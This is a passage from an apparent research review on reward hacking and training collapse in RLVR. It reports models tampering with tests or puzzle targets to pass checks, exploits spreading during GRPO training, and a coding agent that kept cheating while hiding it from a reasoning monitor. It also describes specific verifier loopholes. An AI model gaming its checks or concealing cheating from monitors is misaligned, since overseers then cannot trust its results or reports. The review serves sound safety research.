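| Code, biased verifier | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The monitor's scores are very poor. If half the outputs were shortcuts, flagging every output would score 0.67. But the monitor was GPT-4o, now an old model, so a current one might do better.

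Zhang and colleagues also helped the other two methods by setting their thresholds on examples already labelled as shortcuts or not, which a developer facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their own tests by using the model's average score before training as the threshold. Early certainty also doesn't prove that a model used a loophole, because a model may settle on an answer early if the problem is easy for it or if it memorized the answer, as in the experiments on seen problems.

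A learned grader may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues gave two highly ranked reward models a balanced mix of honest and shortcut solutions. Among the solutions the models accepted, the share that were correct exceeded the share that were honest by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.2 in code.

### Errors in verifiers for mathematics, tool calls and code

Experiments with planted loopholes show what models do with a flaw, but not what kinds of flaw real verifiers have. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tests verifiers before any training. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, code and tool calls (structured requests for another program to do something, such as schedule a meeting), then generated wrong outputs of the kinds that such faults might let through.

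| Verifier | Main fault | Wrong outputs accepted | Checks that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number in the text as the answer | 83% | A clearly marked final answer |
| Tool calls | Checks only that the required fields are present | 87% | Correct values in those fields |
| Code | Runs only visible tests and accepts printed text as a result | 56% | Exact return values and hidden tests |

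Requiring a marked answer cut false acceptances in mathematics from 83% to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. For code, checking return values cut false acceptances from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest. The tool-call verifier needed five more checks to eliminate them, because each check caught a different kind of mistake.

These rates don't measure how often verifiers fail in practice, since Ray chose both the faults and the test cases. The tests of existing software are more informative. Math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. In all ten, the correct number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether these were mistakes depends partly on what counts as an answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all outputs, compared with 90% for math-verify. A widely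 used type of tool-call validator rejected all 80 wrong requests, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

Ray also ran a simple search that kept the output templates with the highest rewards and varied them. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the search reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 15% of its outputs were correct. The search used no language model, so feedback from the reward is enough for an optimizer to find a verifier's faults, at least when the faulty outputs are already among the templates.

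### Exploits in coding tasks

In coding tasks, a model may be able to alter the program that checks its work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recreates this problem on a small scale with Countdown puzzles. The model gets one file with the puzzle and another with the test, can change both, and earns the reward if the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks whether the model solved the original puzzle, so the researchers can measure exactly how often it cheats. They cite several reports of the same kind of test tampering in production training, including MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025).

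Only two of eight models learned to exploit the test through reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzles, even though the same loophole was available to them.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models that had not learned the exploit on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these passed by tampering. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but several picked up the exploit within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached exploit rates of 80% to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final test. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

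So training amplified the effect of fewer than 200 bad examples, which were too few to visibly change a model's behaviour on their own. In a further experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples each time and varied the share that showed cheating. Models trained with a 10% or 20% share began to exploit the test sooner than those trained with 5%.

The exploits became very uniform. When the models cheated, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always altered the test, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target. Both policies collapsed onto a shortcut, and real success at the puzzles stalled or fell as the exploits spread.

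The 7-billion-parameter model cheated 96% of the time when it always chose its most probable token and 85% of the time with ordinary sampling, while the smaller model cheated about 60% of the time either way. Khalifa and colleagues argue from these rates that the larger model had collapsed further. But the rates suggest the opposite, because sampling should make little difference if a policy has put nearly all its probability on one response.

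### When exploits take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how long an exploit takes to spread. They ran GRPO 325 times on programming problems with two small Qwen3 models. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check with a known loophole. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts used the loophole.

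A model that cheated more often before training didn't always reach this point sooner. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

Sampling more rollouts per prompt could make an exploit take over earlier in training, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, just as it is more likely to contain a rare correct solution.

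The exploit also took over earlier when training started with easy problems than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the exploit. Their explanation is consistent with how GRPO works, since it reinforces a rewarded rollout more strongly when fewer others in its group earn the reward.

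In a version of the task where the prompt showed some example tests, the most common false success at first was an ordinary wrong program that happened to pass the examples. Programs that returned the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually became the most common. Training tends to favour whatever is already common, but these programs probably spread because returning the expected outputs works on many problems, whereas an ordinary mistake passes only by luck.

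Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the takeover without a full training run. For each problem, it tracks the probability of a correct solution, an exploit or something else, and updates these probabilities after each simulated batch. Success on one problem can change the probabilities on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs with the smaller model and used it to predict the median takeover step for the larger one. The average error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the target setup.

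They then used the simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would delay the exploit. In real training, the exploit took nearly twice as long on average to take over with these orders as with four standard ones. A better order only delays the exploit, because using the loophole still gets as much reward as a correct solution.

### Does training favour the simpler solution?

One theory is that training prefers whichever rewarded solution is easier to learn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, state it in terms of two features of a problem. The reasoning feature C is the structure that determines the right answer. The shortcut feature S is a pattern that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. They make two main assumptions:

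- On the training data, once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward.
- S is much easier to learn than C.

The first assumption implies that a model that uses only S can earn as much reward as one that also uses C. The second implies that training should reach the S-only model sooner. The model then learns nothing about C beyond what S already provides. In the train puzzles, S would be the names and labels of the trains, and C would be the rule that connects the labels to the cars.

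The theorem shows that a solution based only on the shortcut exists, but the claim that training prefers it rests almost entirely on the second assumption. The paper also defines ease of learning by how many examples a model would need if it started from random parameters. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, for which the easiest behaviour to learn is often one it already shows occasionally. In the Countdown experiment, the loophole was equally simple for all eight models, but only two found it unaided, and several others adopted it after seeing a few examples. A model's existing tendencies therefore seem to matter as much as simplicity.

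To test the theory, Chen and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic in 472 mathematics problems. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They compared models rewarded during training for the final answer with models rewarded for each step.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Normal rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Rewards for each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |

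Models rewarded for final answers often restated the new order of operations correctly and then went back to the usual one. Rewards for each step clearly helped, and the pattern was the same for a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model. However, using the usual order is a habit from pretraining, not a flaw in a verifier. The comparison also has no scores from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether rewards for final answers strengthened the habit or failed to remove it.

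### Small changes in reward, large changes in behaviour

The other theory concerns ties. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) asks how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly. The value of an action is the total reward a policy can expect if it takes that action and then does as well as possible. Xu shows that values change smoothly. If no single reward changes by more than δ, no value changes by more than δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

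A small change in the reward can completely change which policy is optimal. If an honest solution and a shortcut both earn a reward of 1, any mixture of the two is optimal. If the shortcut is slightly shorter and the developer adds a bonus of 0.001 for brevity, the only optimal policy is to use the shortcut every time. A bonus of the same size for showing valid steps would instead make the honest solution the only optimal one. Such ties are common in RLVR because the verifier gives the same reward to everything it accepts.

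An entropy bonus removes the jump. With a bonus of strength α, the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = 0.1, the extra 0.001 of reward changes an even split to about 50.2% and 49.8%. At α = 0.0001, it makes the higher-reward option about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The policy still changes smoothly with reward, but in practice the change would look like a jump, as with a very weak KL penalty.

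Xu's result assumes an exactly optimal policy and, as Xu says, leaves out the dynamics of training. It also concerns what happens when the reward changes. The reward stayed the same throughout the train experiment, so the sudden split at step 250 is not an example of a policy cliff.

The experimental evidence is fairly limited. Xu slightly changed one of three reward models used to train a 72-billion-parameter model, and scores on several safety benchmarks changed considerably. But this compares only two trained models, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

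Xu also points to experiments at OpenAI with coding agents. o3-mini's rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80% during training when the grader checked only whether the tests passed, but the model learned not to cheat when the grader penalized tampering. In a related experiment, the researchers penalized an agent whenever its written reasoning revealed an attempt to cheat. The agent solved more tasks honestly than before but kept cheating, and its reasoning almost never revealed this.

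Xu interprets this as a jump from one strategy to another. But the penalty may have been large, and a large change in reward can change behaviour without any discontinuity. A simpler explanation is that the new reward still reinforced cheating and now also reinforced hiding it.

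## Models that learn to skip the reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward with or without written reasoning, so training can shorten or remove the reasoning. *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting models choose their own format. The researchers trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Yi), on mathematics, programming and logic problems. They used GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, a variant of an older policy-gradient method.

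Under the strict reward, an output had to contain a marked thinking block followed by a marked answer block. The flexible reward also accepted several alternating blocks, or an answer block alone. A valid format earned 3 points and an invalid one lost 4. A correct answer earned another 3, and a wrong one lost 5.

The models stopped using the thinking block in every run with the flexible reward. Accuracy was higher with the strict reward in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task, and the average difference across all 24 was 3.6 points in its favor. The largest gap was for Gemma-3 12B on GSM8K, which scored 94.6% with the strict reward and 86.4% with the flexible one.

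But a model can drop the thinking block and still reason. Of three sample outputs in the paper, all with wrong answers, two work through the problem inside the answer block and one gives only a number. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes a similar problem when correct answers without thinking get a higher reward, since a model can output the no-thinking label and reason anyway. The prompts also differed, which may explain part of the accuracy gap. The strict prompt told the model to think first, while the flexible one offered thinking as an option for when the model was "not comfortable answering the question".

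### Splitting the reward into easy and hard parts

Sanyal and colleagues then rewarded three formats separately. The easy one required only a boxed final answer, the medium one required the box to be inside an answer block, and the hard one also required a thinking block before the answer block. When the rewards were equal, the models learned the formats in order of difficulty, with the easy reward levelling off within 200 to 300 steps. Some of this order is unavoidable, because any output in the hard format also earned the other two rewards. The paper's introduction reports that the models never learned the hard format, but its results describe the reward for that format rising last.

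In the next experiment, the hard format earned four times as much reward as the easy one and twice as much as the medium one. The models still learned the easy format first and made little progress on the others for 150 to 200 steps, then learned both together. The easy format kept its head start, but the models did go on to learn the thinking format, whereas the abstract describes the format collapse as persisting at four times the weight.

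A third experiment made the formats mutually exclusive and gave them equal rewards. Every run settled on the easy format, and the rewards for the other two never rose. This is the clearest preference in the paper, but it is a preference about tags, since the easy format only required the output to end with a boxed answer and allowed any amount of reasoning before it. The rule for the hard format also did not allow a line break between the two blocks, so a model could follow the prompt and still miss the reward.

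### How a worse format can win

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that training favors whichever reward is easiest to learn, which is similar to the simplicity theory of shortcuts. The growth rate q(m − M) from the number puzzles suggests a more specific mechanism. Here q is the share of rollouts that use a format, m is their average reward, and M is the average reward over all rollouts.

Suppose half of a model's rollouts answer directly and earn 0.8 on average, a tenth think first and earn 0.9, and the rest are malformed and earn nothing. The mean reward M is then 0.49. The logit for direct answers grows at 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.155, and the logit for thinking at 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.041, so direct answers become more likely relative to thinking even though thinking earns more. Once the malformed outputs are gone and 95% of rollouts answer directly, the gap between the logits shrinks, but at only about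 a twelfth of the speed at which it first grew. By then, 77% of groups of five rollouts (the group size in the GRPO and DAPO runs) contain no thinking.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a plain policy gradient without sampling noise can steadily raise expected reward while making the best response less likely. In its example, the best response starts with a probability of one in six, another response receives slightly less reward, and many others receive none. The second-best response gains probability at the expense of the best one, which becomes exponentially rare before it can recover.

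The KL penalty affected how quickly models found the short format. A model trained with a coefficient of 0.1 moved far from its starting point, shortened its outputs and earned a high reward, while one trained with 0.3 stayed closer, wrote more and earned less. In another run, the KL divergence rose sharply at about step 600, just before the reward jumped and the length dropped. The model therefore learned the short format rather than drifting into it.

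The stronger penalty probably only delayed the change. Even with a penalty of 0.3, the odds of a valid format at the penalized optimum are exp(7/0.3), or about 14 billion, times the starting odds, so either penalty eventually allows almost perfect formatting. The optimum also keeps the starting ratio between correct answers with and without thinking, so it doesn't explain why thinking would disappear.

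Another possible cause is that GRPO averages over the tokens in each response. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trained a model whose first token selects long or short reasoning. That token has a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token solution and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token one, so the model learns less from each choice of long reasoning. Under plain GRPO, the model soon collapsed to one mode. But Sanyal and colleagues saw the thinking block disappear under DAPO too, whose formula gives every token in a group equal weight.

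Training can also make a model reason more. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, where the prompt supplies an empty thinking block. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its internal activations moved toward those of its thinking mode, in which it already scored 74%. When Zhu and colleagues reset a small part of the activations that separates the two modes, 75% of the gain disappeared. "Path of least resistance" is therefore too broad, at least if it means that training always favours less reasoning.

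### Training on a single problem

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer loss of reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained with GRPO on one geometry problem. The problem requires several steps with parallel lines and angles, but a rollout containing only the boxed answer, 40, earned the full reward. By step 58, the mean response length had fallen from 510.7 tokens to 45.7, and accuracy had dropped on three benchmarks.

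| Accuracy | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.398 | 0.253 |
| MATH-500 | 0.650 | 0.484 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.307 | 0.219 |

GRPO reinforces a lucky answer given without reasoning most strongly when it is the only correct rollout in its group. The paper's version of GRPO also averages the update over each rollout's tokens, so a token in a 10-token answer gets 50 times the weight of one in a 500-token solution.

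Most of the drop in length came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell. The delay is probably because leaving out steps shortens the output immediately but lowers accuracy only when the missing steps matter. Trainers can also track length on every rollout without running a benchmark, which makes it a useful early warning. But a drop in length is only a reason to test the model, because outputs can also get shorter when the model cuts padding.

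Training on one problem can help or harm a model, and the outcome seems to depend on what earns the reward. In a set of 30 such runs, all 20 with easy or medium problems raised accuracy on MATH-500. Of the ten runs with hard problems, four raised accuracy from 64.0% to as much as 71.4%, three barely changed it, with the reward staying at zero, and three lowered it, one to 48.0%. One of the harmful problems asked for the cost of 14 days of pills, but its listed answer was the cost of a single day, so the verifier rejected correct solutions.

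### Length penalties and nearly equal rewards

Some rewards favour short answers by accident, as one of the confidence rewards did. Developers also reward brevity on purpose, because long reasoning is expensive to run. Rewarding brevity often ruins accuracy, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, attribute to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

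Suppose correct rollouts earn 1, and wrong ones lose 0.01 for every 8,000 tokens. The advantages in three groups of four would be:

| Group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Two correct; two wrong, with 1,000 and 4,000 tokens | +1.000, +1.000, −0.996, −1.004 |
| All wrong, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All wrong, with 2,000, 2,010, 2,020 and 2,030 tokens | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

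In the mixed group, the shorter wrong answer has an edge of less than 0.01. This pressure is weak but always favors shorter answers, so it can add up over many updates. In the other two groups, the rollouts' rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference until it matters as much as correctness normally does. A gap of 10 tokens counts as much as a gap of 1,000, and a penalty ten times as strong would produce the same advantages.

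When the lengths in a group are nearly equal, a trivial difference between them can produce a large update. The advantage remains finite, although Lee and colleagues write that it diverges to infinity as the lengths become equal. In a group of G rollouts, no advantage can exceed the square root of G − 1, which is 3.9 for 16 rollouts. The small constant that implementations add to the divisor also weakens the effect of the tiniest gaps.

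The same thing happens in all-correct groups if short correct answers earn a bonus, since the longer correct solutions then get negative advantages. A policy with 90% accuracy on a problem produces an all-correct group of 16 about 19% of the time. Mixed groups can have this problem too. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six rollouts are correct, and a length penalty cuts their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest correct rollout falls from +1 to slightly below zero, so training discourages it.

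In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B five times with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers. Three of the runs also applied a length term to wrong answers. All three collapsed, and their MATH-500 accuracy fell from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%. One of the two runs without this term also collapsed.

The bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause than length penalties on wrong answers, since all five runs had it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the penalties are the main cause, but under their own formulas, the penalty in those three runs was larger for short wrong answers than for long ones, so it pushed wrong answers to become longer. Another method that collapsed gave every wrong answer the same −1.

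A second warning sign appeared about 200 steps before accuracy fell, when the share of groups with identical rewards passed 50%. In stable runs, the share stayed below 35%.

### When a direct answer is good enough

On some tasks, models score about as well or better when they skip the reasoning. *Perception-R1* (2025) found that explicit thinking lowered scores on all four of its visual perception tasks. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model produces a final answer from several candidate solutions. During training, its thinking often shrank to a copy of the placeholder text in the instructions, and a version trained without thinking did only slightly worse.

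Results on subjective judgments are more mixed. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models on four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as whether a user's query breaks sensitivity guidelines. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: direct | Reasoning | After GRPO | Mistral-7B: direct | Reasoning | After GRPO |
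|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 |
| Quality of text | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| Quality of chosen title | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 |

Reasoning helped Mistral on every task and GRPO improved it further, while Qwen got worse on three of the four. Dong and colleagues suggest that Qwen's mathematical training gave it a rigid style of reasoning that is poorly suited to these tasks. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two models differ in many other ways. A proprietary general-purpose model also scored slightly higher without reasoning on three of the tasks.

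On the query sensitivity task, GRPO training shortened Qwen's responses from about 300 tokens to 170, and its score fell to almost exactly the score for answering directly. Dong and colleagues think this happened because guessing improved faster than reasoning early in training. Token averaging can't be the whole cause, because Qwen's scores fell on the same three tasks under Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't use it.

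In this case, the loss was avoidable. Dong and colleagues added a bonus for longer responses, up to 1,000 tokens, but only when the answer was correct, and Qwen's query sensitivity score rose to 0.851. Length alone did not produce this gain. When the reward increased with length whether or not the answer was correct, the model wrote nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit and scored 0.210. When the reward steered every response toward 1,000 tokens, the model added filler and scored 0.760.

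Before GRPO training, Qwen scored higher on response sensitivity without reasoning than with it. After training, it scored lower than it had in either mode, so shorter reasoning did not give it the benefit of answering directly.

### Shorter reasoning that still transfers

Testing on other benchmarks can show whether a model has become efficient or lost ability. Lee and colleagues propose ACOER, a method that rewards brevity only in correct answers, compares each answer's length with that of recent correct solutions, and reduces the brevity bonus when accuracy drops. They tested Qwen3-1.7B on four benchmarks, three of them harder than MATH-500.

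| Training | Tokens, MATH-500 | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,553 | 88.8% | 76.4% | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| ACOER | 2,134 | 88.4% | 78.1% | 36.7% | 55.3% |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers (stable run) | 2,255 | 84.4% | 70.9% | 10.0% | 33.2% |
| Length penalty on all answers | 561 | 68.0% | 40.2% | 0.0% | 32.5% |

ACOER used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and kept its accuracy on the other benchmarks. The model with the fixed bonus wrote solutions of nearly the same length and lost only 4.4 points on MATH-500, so Lee and colleagues counted its run as stable. But it lost 22 points on OlympiadBench, so solution length and MATH-500 accuracy were not enough to judge how much ability it had lost.

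A model can also save tokens by reasoning only on problems that need it. After Fang and colleagues gave the mode token its own weight, their 1.5-billion-parameter model chose long reasoning on all AIME 2024 problems but only 13% of GSM8K problems. On GSM8K, it used a third of the original reasoning model's tokens and was slightly more accurate. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on AIME, but from 86.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500, where it used long reasoning about half the time.

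ACOER also lowered accuracy on difficult problems. On the hardest level of MATH-500, it cut tokens by 53%, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. On the easiest level, it cut tokens by 79% with no loss of accuracy.

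## Agents whose reasoning stops depending on the task

In each turn, a language-model agent writes some reasoning and an action, then receives the result. It continues until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. A rollout is the whole exchange, and the reward depends mostly on how it ends. Training can shorten an agent's reasoning, as it does for models that answer in one turn. It can also leave the reasoning fluent and varied but unrelated to the task.

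Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO in four environments:

- Bandit is a single choice between two named arms of a slot machine. In one version, Phoenix always pays 0.15 and Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time.
- In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box onto a target in a small grid. It can't pull the box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
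- In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.
- In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request.

Both algorithms worked on WebShop, but success in Bandit and Sokoban rose at first and then collapsed. The reasoning had become repetitive, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. Before training, the Bandit model speculated about what the arms' names might mean, for example that a dragon suggests strength and reliability. By step 150 it wrote variations of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. Dragon does have the higher average reward, so the model's choice in this example was still good.

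The reasoning also got shorter:

| Average tokens of reasoning | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit with misleading names | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |

One Sokoban rollout shows why a reward for success does little to keep a model's reasoning sound. The model wrote that it had reached the target and needed to push it, although only boxes can be pushed. It moved right twice, into a wall, and then up, which happened to push the box next to the target. Two turns later it solved the puzzle, and the reward reinforced the confused plan along with the moves.

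Reasoning was still useful in Bandit. On a new pair of arms, a model trained to reason chose correctly 100% of the time, and one trained without reasoning 81%. In Sokoban, a model trained to reason solved 21.5% of the puzzles, and one trained without reasoning 20.7%. Both failed about four puzzles out of five, so the comparison is a poor test of whether reasoning helps. Fine-tuning on solutions from a search program reached 74.6%, which shows that a model of this kind can learn to solve most of the puzzles.

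### Varied reasoning that ignores the prompt

The Echo Trap is easy to see because the outputs repeat one another. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, describes a failure called template collapse, which policy entropy can miss. The model's reasoning still varies from one rollout to the next, but it uses the same set of phrases whatever the prompt contains.

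Let X be the prompt, including everything that has happened so far in the rollout, and Z the reasoning that follows it. A standard identity of information theory splits the overall variety of the reasoning into two parts:

H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X;Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning Z across all prompts X. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed, which researchers approximate when they track policy entropy. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it.

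Suppose there are two equally common prompts and four templates for reasoning about them. The policy can keep two templates for each prompt, or use all four equally often for both:

| Use of the templates | Overall entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for one prompt, the other two for the other | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| All four for both prompts | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0 |

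If training moves the policy from the first row to the second, its conditional entropy doubles, but its reasoning no longer depends on the prompt at all. Someone watching for a fall in entropy would therefore mistake the run for a healthy one.

### Measuring dependence during training

Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, because that would require summing over all possible texts. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the rollouts in a training batch:

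1. For each piece of reasoning, they compute the probability that the model would write it after its own prompt, and after each of the other prompts in the batch.
2. They check whether its own prompt gives the highest probability. The share of reasoning for which this is true is the retrieval accuracy. With eight prompts, reasoning that ignores the prompt would score about 12.5%.
3. For a continuous measure, they take the log-probability under the right prompt and subtract the logarithm of the average probability over all prompts in the batch. They then average over the reasoning samples.

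In the first row of the example, each template has a probability of 1/2 under its own prompt and an average probability of 1/4 over both prompts, so the difference between the logarithms is ln 2. In the second row, both probabilities are 1/4, so the difference is zero. The versions used in training also adjust for the length of the text and smooth the result over time.

In runs without any remedy, this measure fell before task success did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and degrees of filtering (described below), the rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for the best version of the mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

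A correlation of 0.39 is useful but modest, and some runs go against it. In one set of Sokoban runs, the untreated agent had a retrieval accuracy of 54% and solved 17% of the puzzles. Selecting training prompts by response length raised retrieval accuracy to 91%, the highest in the set, but the agent solved 16% of the puzzles. The agent that solved the most, 45%, had a retrieval accuracy of only 36%. Reasoning that copies the puzzle into its first line would also be easy to match with its prompt, even if the plan ignored the puzzle. A high retrieval accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the agent reasons well, although a low retrieval accuracy is a good reason to read the outputs.

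### When the reward has little to teach

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by comparing two parts of each update. The task gradient comes from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. The regularization gradient comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which don't depend on the reward. If V is the variance of the reward for a prompt, then

size of the task gradient ≤ C · √V

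where C depends on how strongly the rollouts' probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. With rewards of 1 and 0, √V is 0.5 for a prompt the agent solves half the time, and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. The limit on the task gradient is thus five times lower for the second prompt, while regularization acts on both at full strength. When most prompts are like the second, regularization dominates training, and the account holds that it wears away the differences between the agent's responses to different tasks.

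Gradient measurements fit the first half of this account. When the group sorted prompts into six sets by reward variance, the task gradient grew from the lowest-variance set to the highest, while the regularization gradient stayed flat.

GRPO complicates the argument because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor √V and magnifies small differences in reward, as it did with length penalties. The paper's appendix shows that the effect of random noise in the reward then grows as 1/V. Under GRPO, prompts with little reward variance may therefore do harm through noise rather than by letting regularization dominate the update.

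The second half of the account, in which regularization erases the dependence on the prompt, is more doubtful. An entropy bonus could do this, because it rewards variety for each prompt separately and so would favour the move from the first row of the table to the second. But a KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's response to the same prompt, so it should preserve whatever dependence that model had. The paper proves a version of this. In its training curves, mutual information fell in the untreated run but held steady in runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a remedy. If these terms were the main cause of template collapse, adding them should have made it worse.

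### Training only on prompts with varied rewards

If prompts with nearly equal rewards cause the damage, leaving them out should help, and the first RAGEN experiments had already suggested that it does. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Updating on only the 75% of prompts with the most varied rewards kept training stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and updating on only the most varied half avoided the collapse.

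Wang and colleagues vary the number of prompts used from batch to batch. They rank the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, the first three add up to 9.5 out of 10, so the trainer updates on only those three. DAPO's dynamic sampling is a milder version of this method that drops only prompts with zero reward variance.

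The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's peak success rate, in percent, without and then with filtering. MetaMathQA is a set of math problems.

| Task | PPO | DAPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9 → 28.9 | 16.2 → 21.3 | 12.1 → 21.1 | 12.1 → 11.7 |
| Frozen Lake | 67.0 → 77.9 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 23.2 → 23.8 |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6 → 93.2 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 91.2 → 92.6 |
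| Countdown | 97.9 → 97.9 | 95.7 → 97.3 | 95.7 → 97.9 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Filtering usually helped, and it cut the time per training step by 26% to 41% in Sokoban. Nearly all the large gains were on the two grid games. Their size is uncertain, because the paper reports gains ranging from 8 to 20 points in different places for what appears to be the same PPO comparison on Sokoban. Peak scores also can't show whether filtering prevents a collapse later in the run.

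A more direct test trained four separate Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts in every batch:

| Prompts used | Success | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The lower success in the last two rows is expected, since those models had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The fall in mutual information is more informative because it shows that updates on prompts with little difference in reward are associated with weaker dependence on the task, as the theory predicts. To show that regularization is responsible, the experiment would have to vary the regularization while keeping the prompts the same.

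Filtering should also stop working when rewards vary by chance, because high variance then no longer indicates that the model can learn from a prompt. In Frozen Lake, filtering had a clear advantage when up to half of the movement was random, but none at 80% and above.

### Tool calls that break down

Other agents fail more visibly because they stop producing usable actions. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained two small Qwen models with GRPO on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. An agent earned a positive reward only if it completed the whole interaction. Average scores on a held-out set fell from 3.5% to zero for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from 12.5% to 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B.

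The breakdown involved control tokens, which mark where a tool call starts and ends and where the model's turn ends. At first, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then stray call markers began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually, most outputs consisted of just two markers, one opening a tool call and the next ending the turn.

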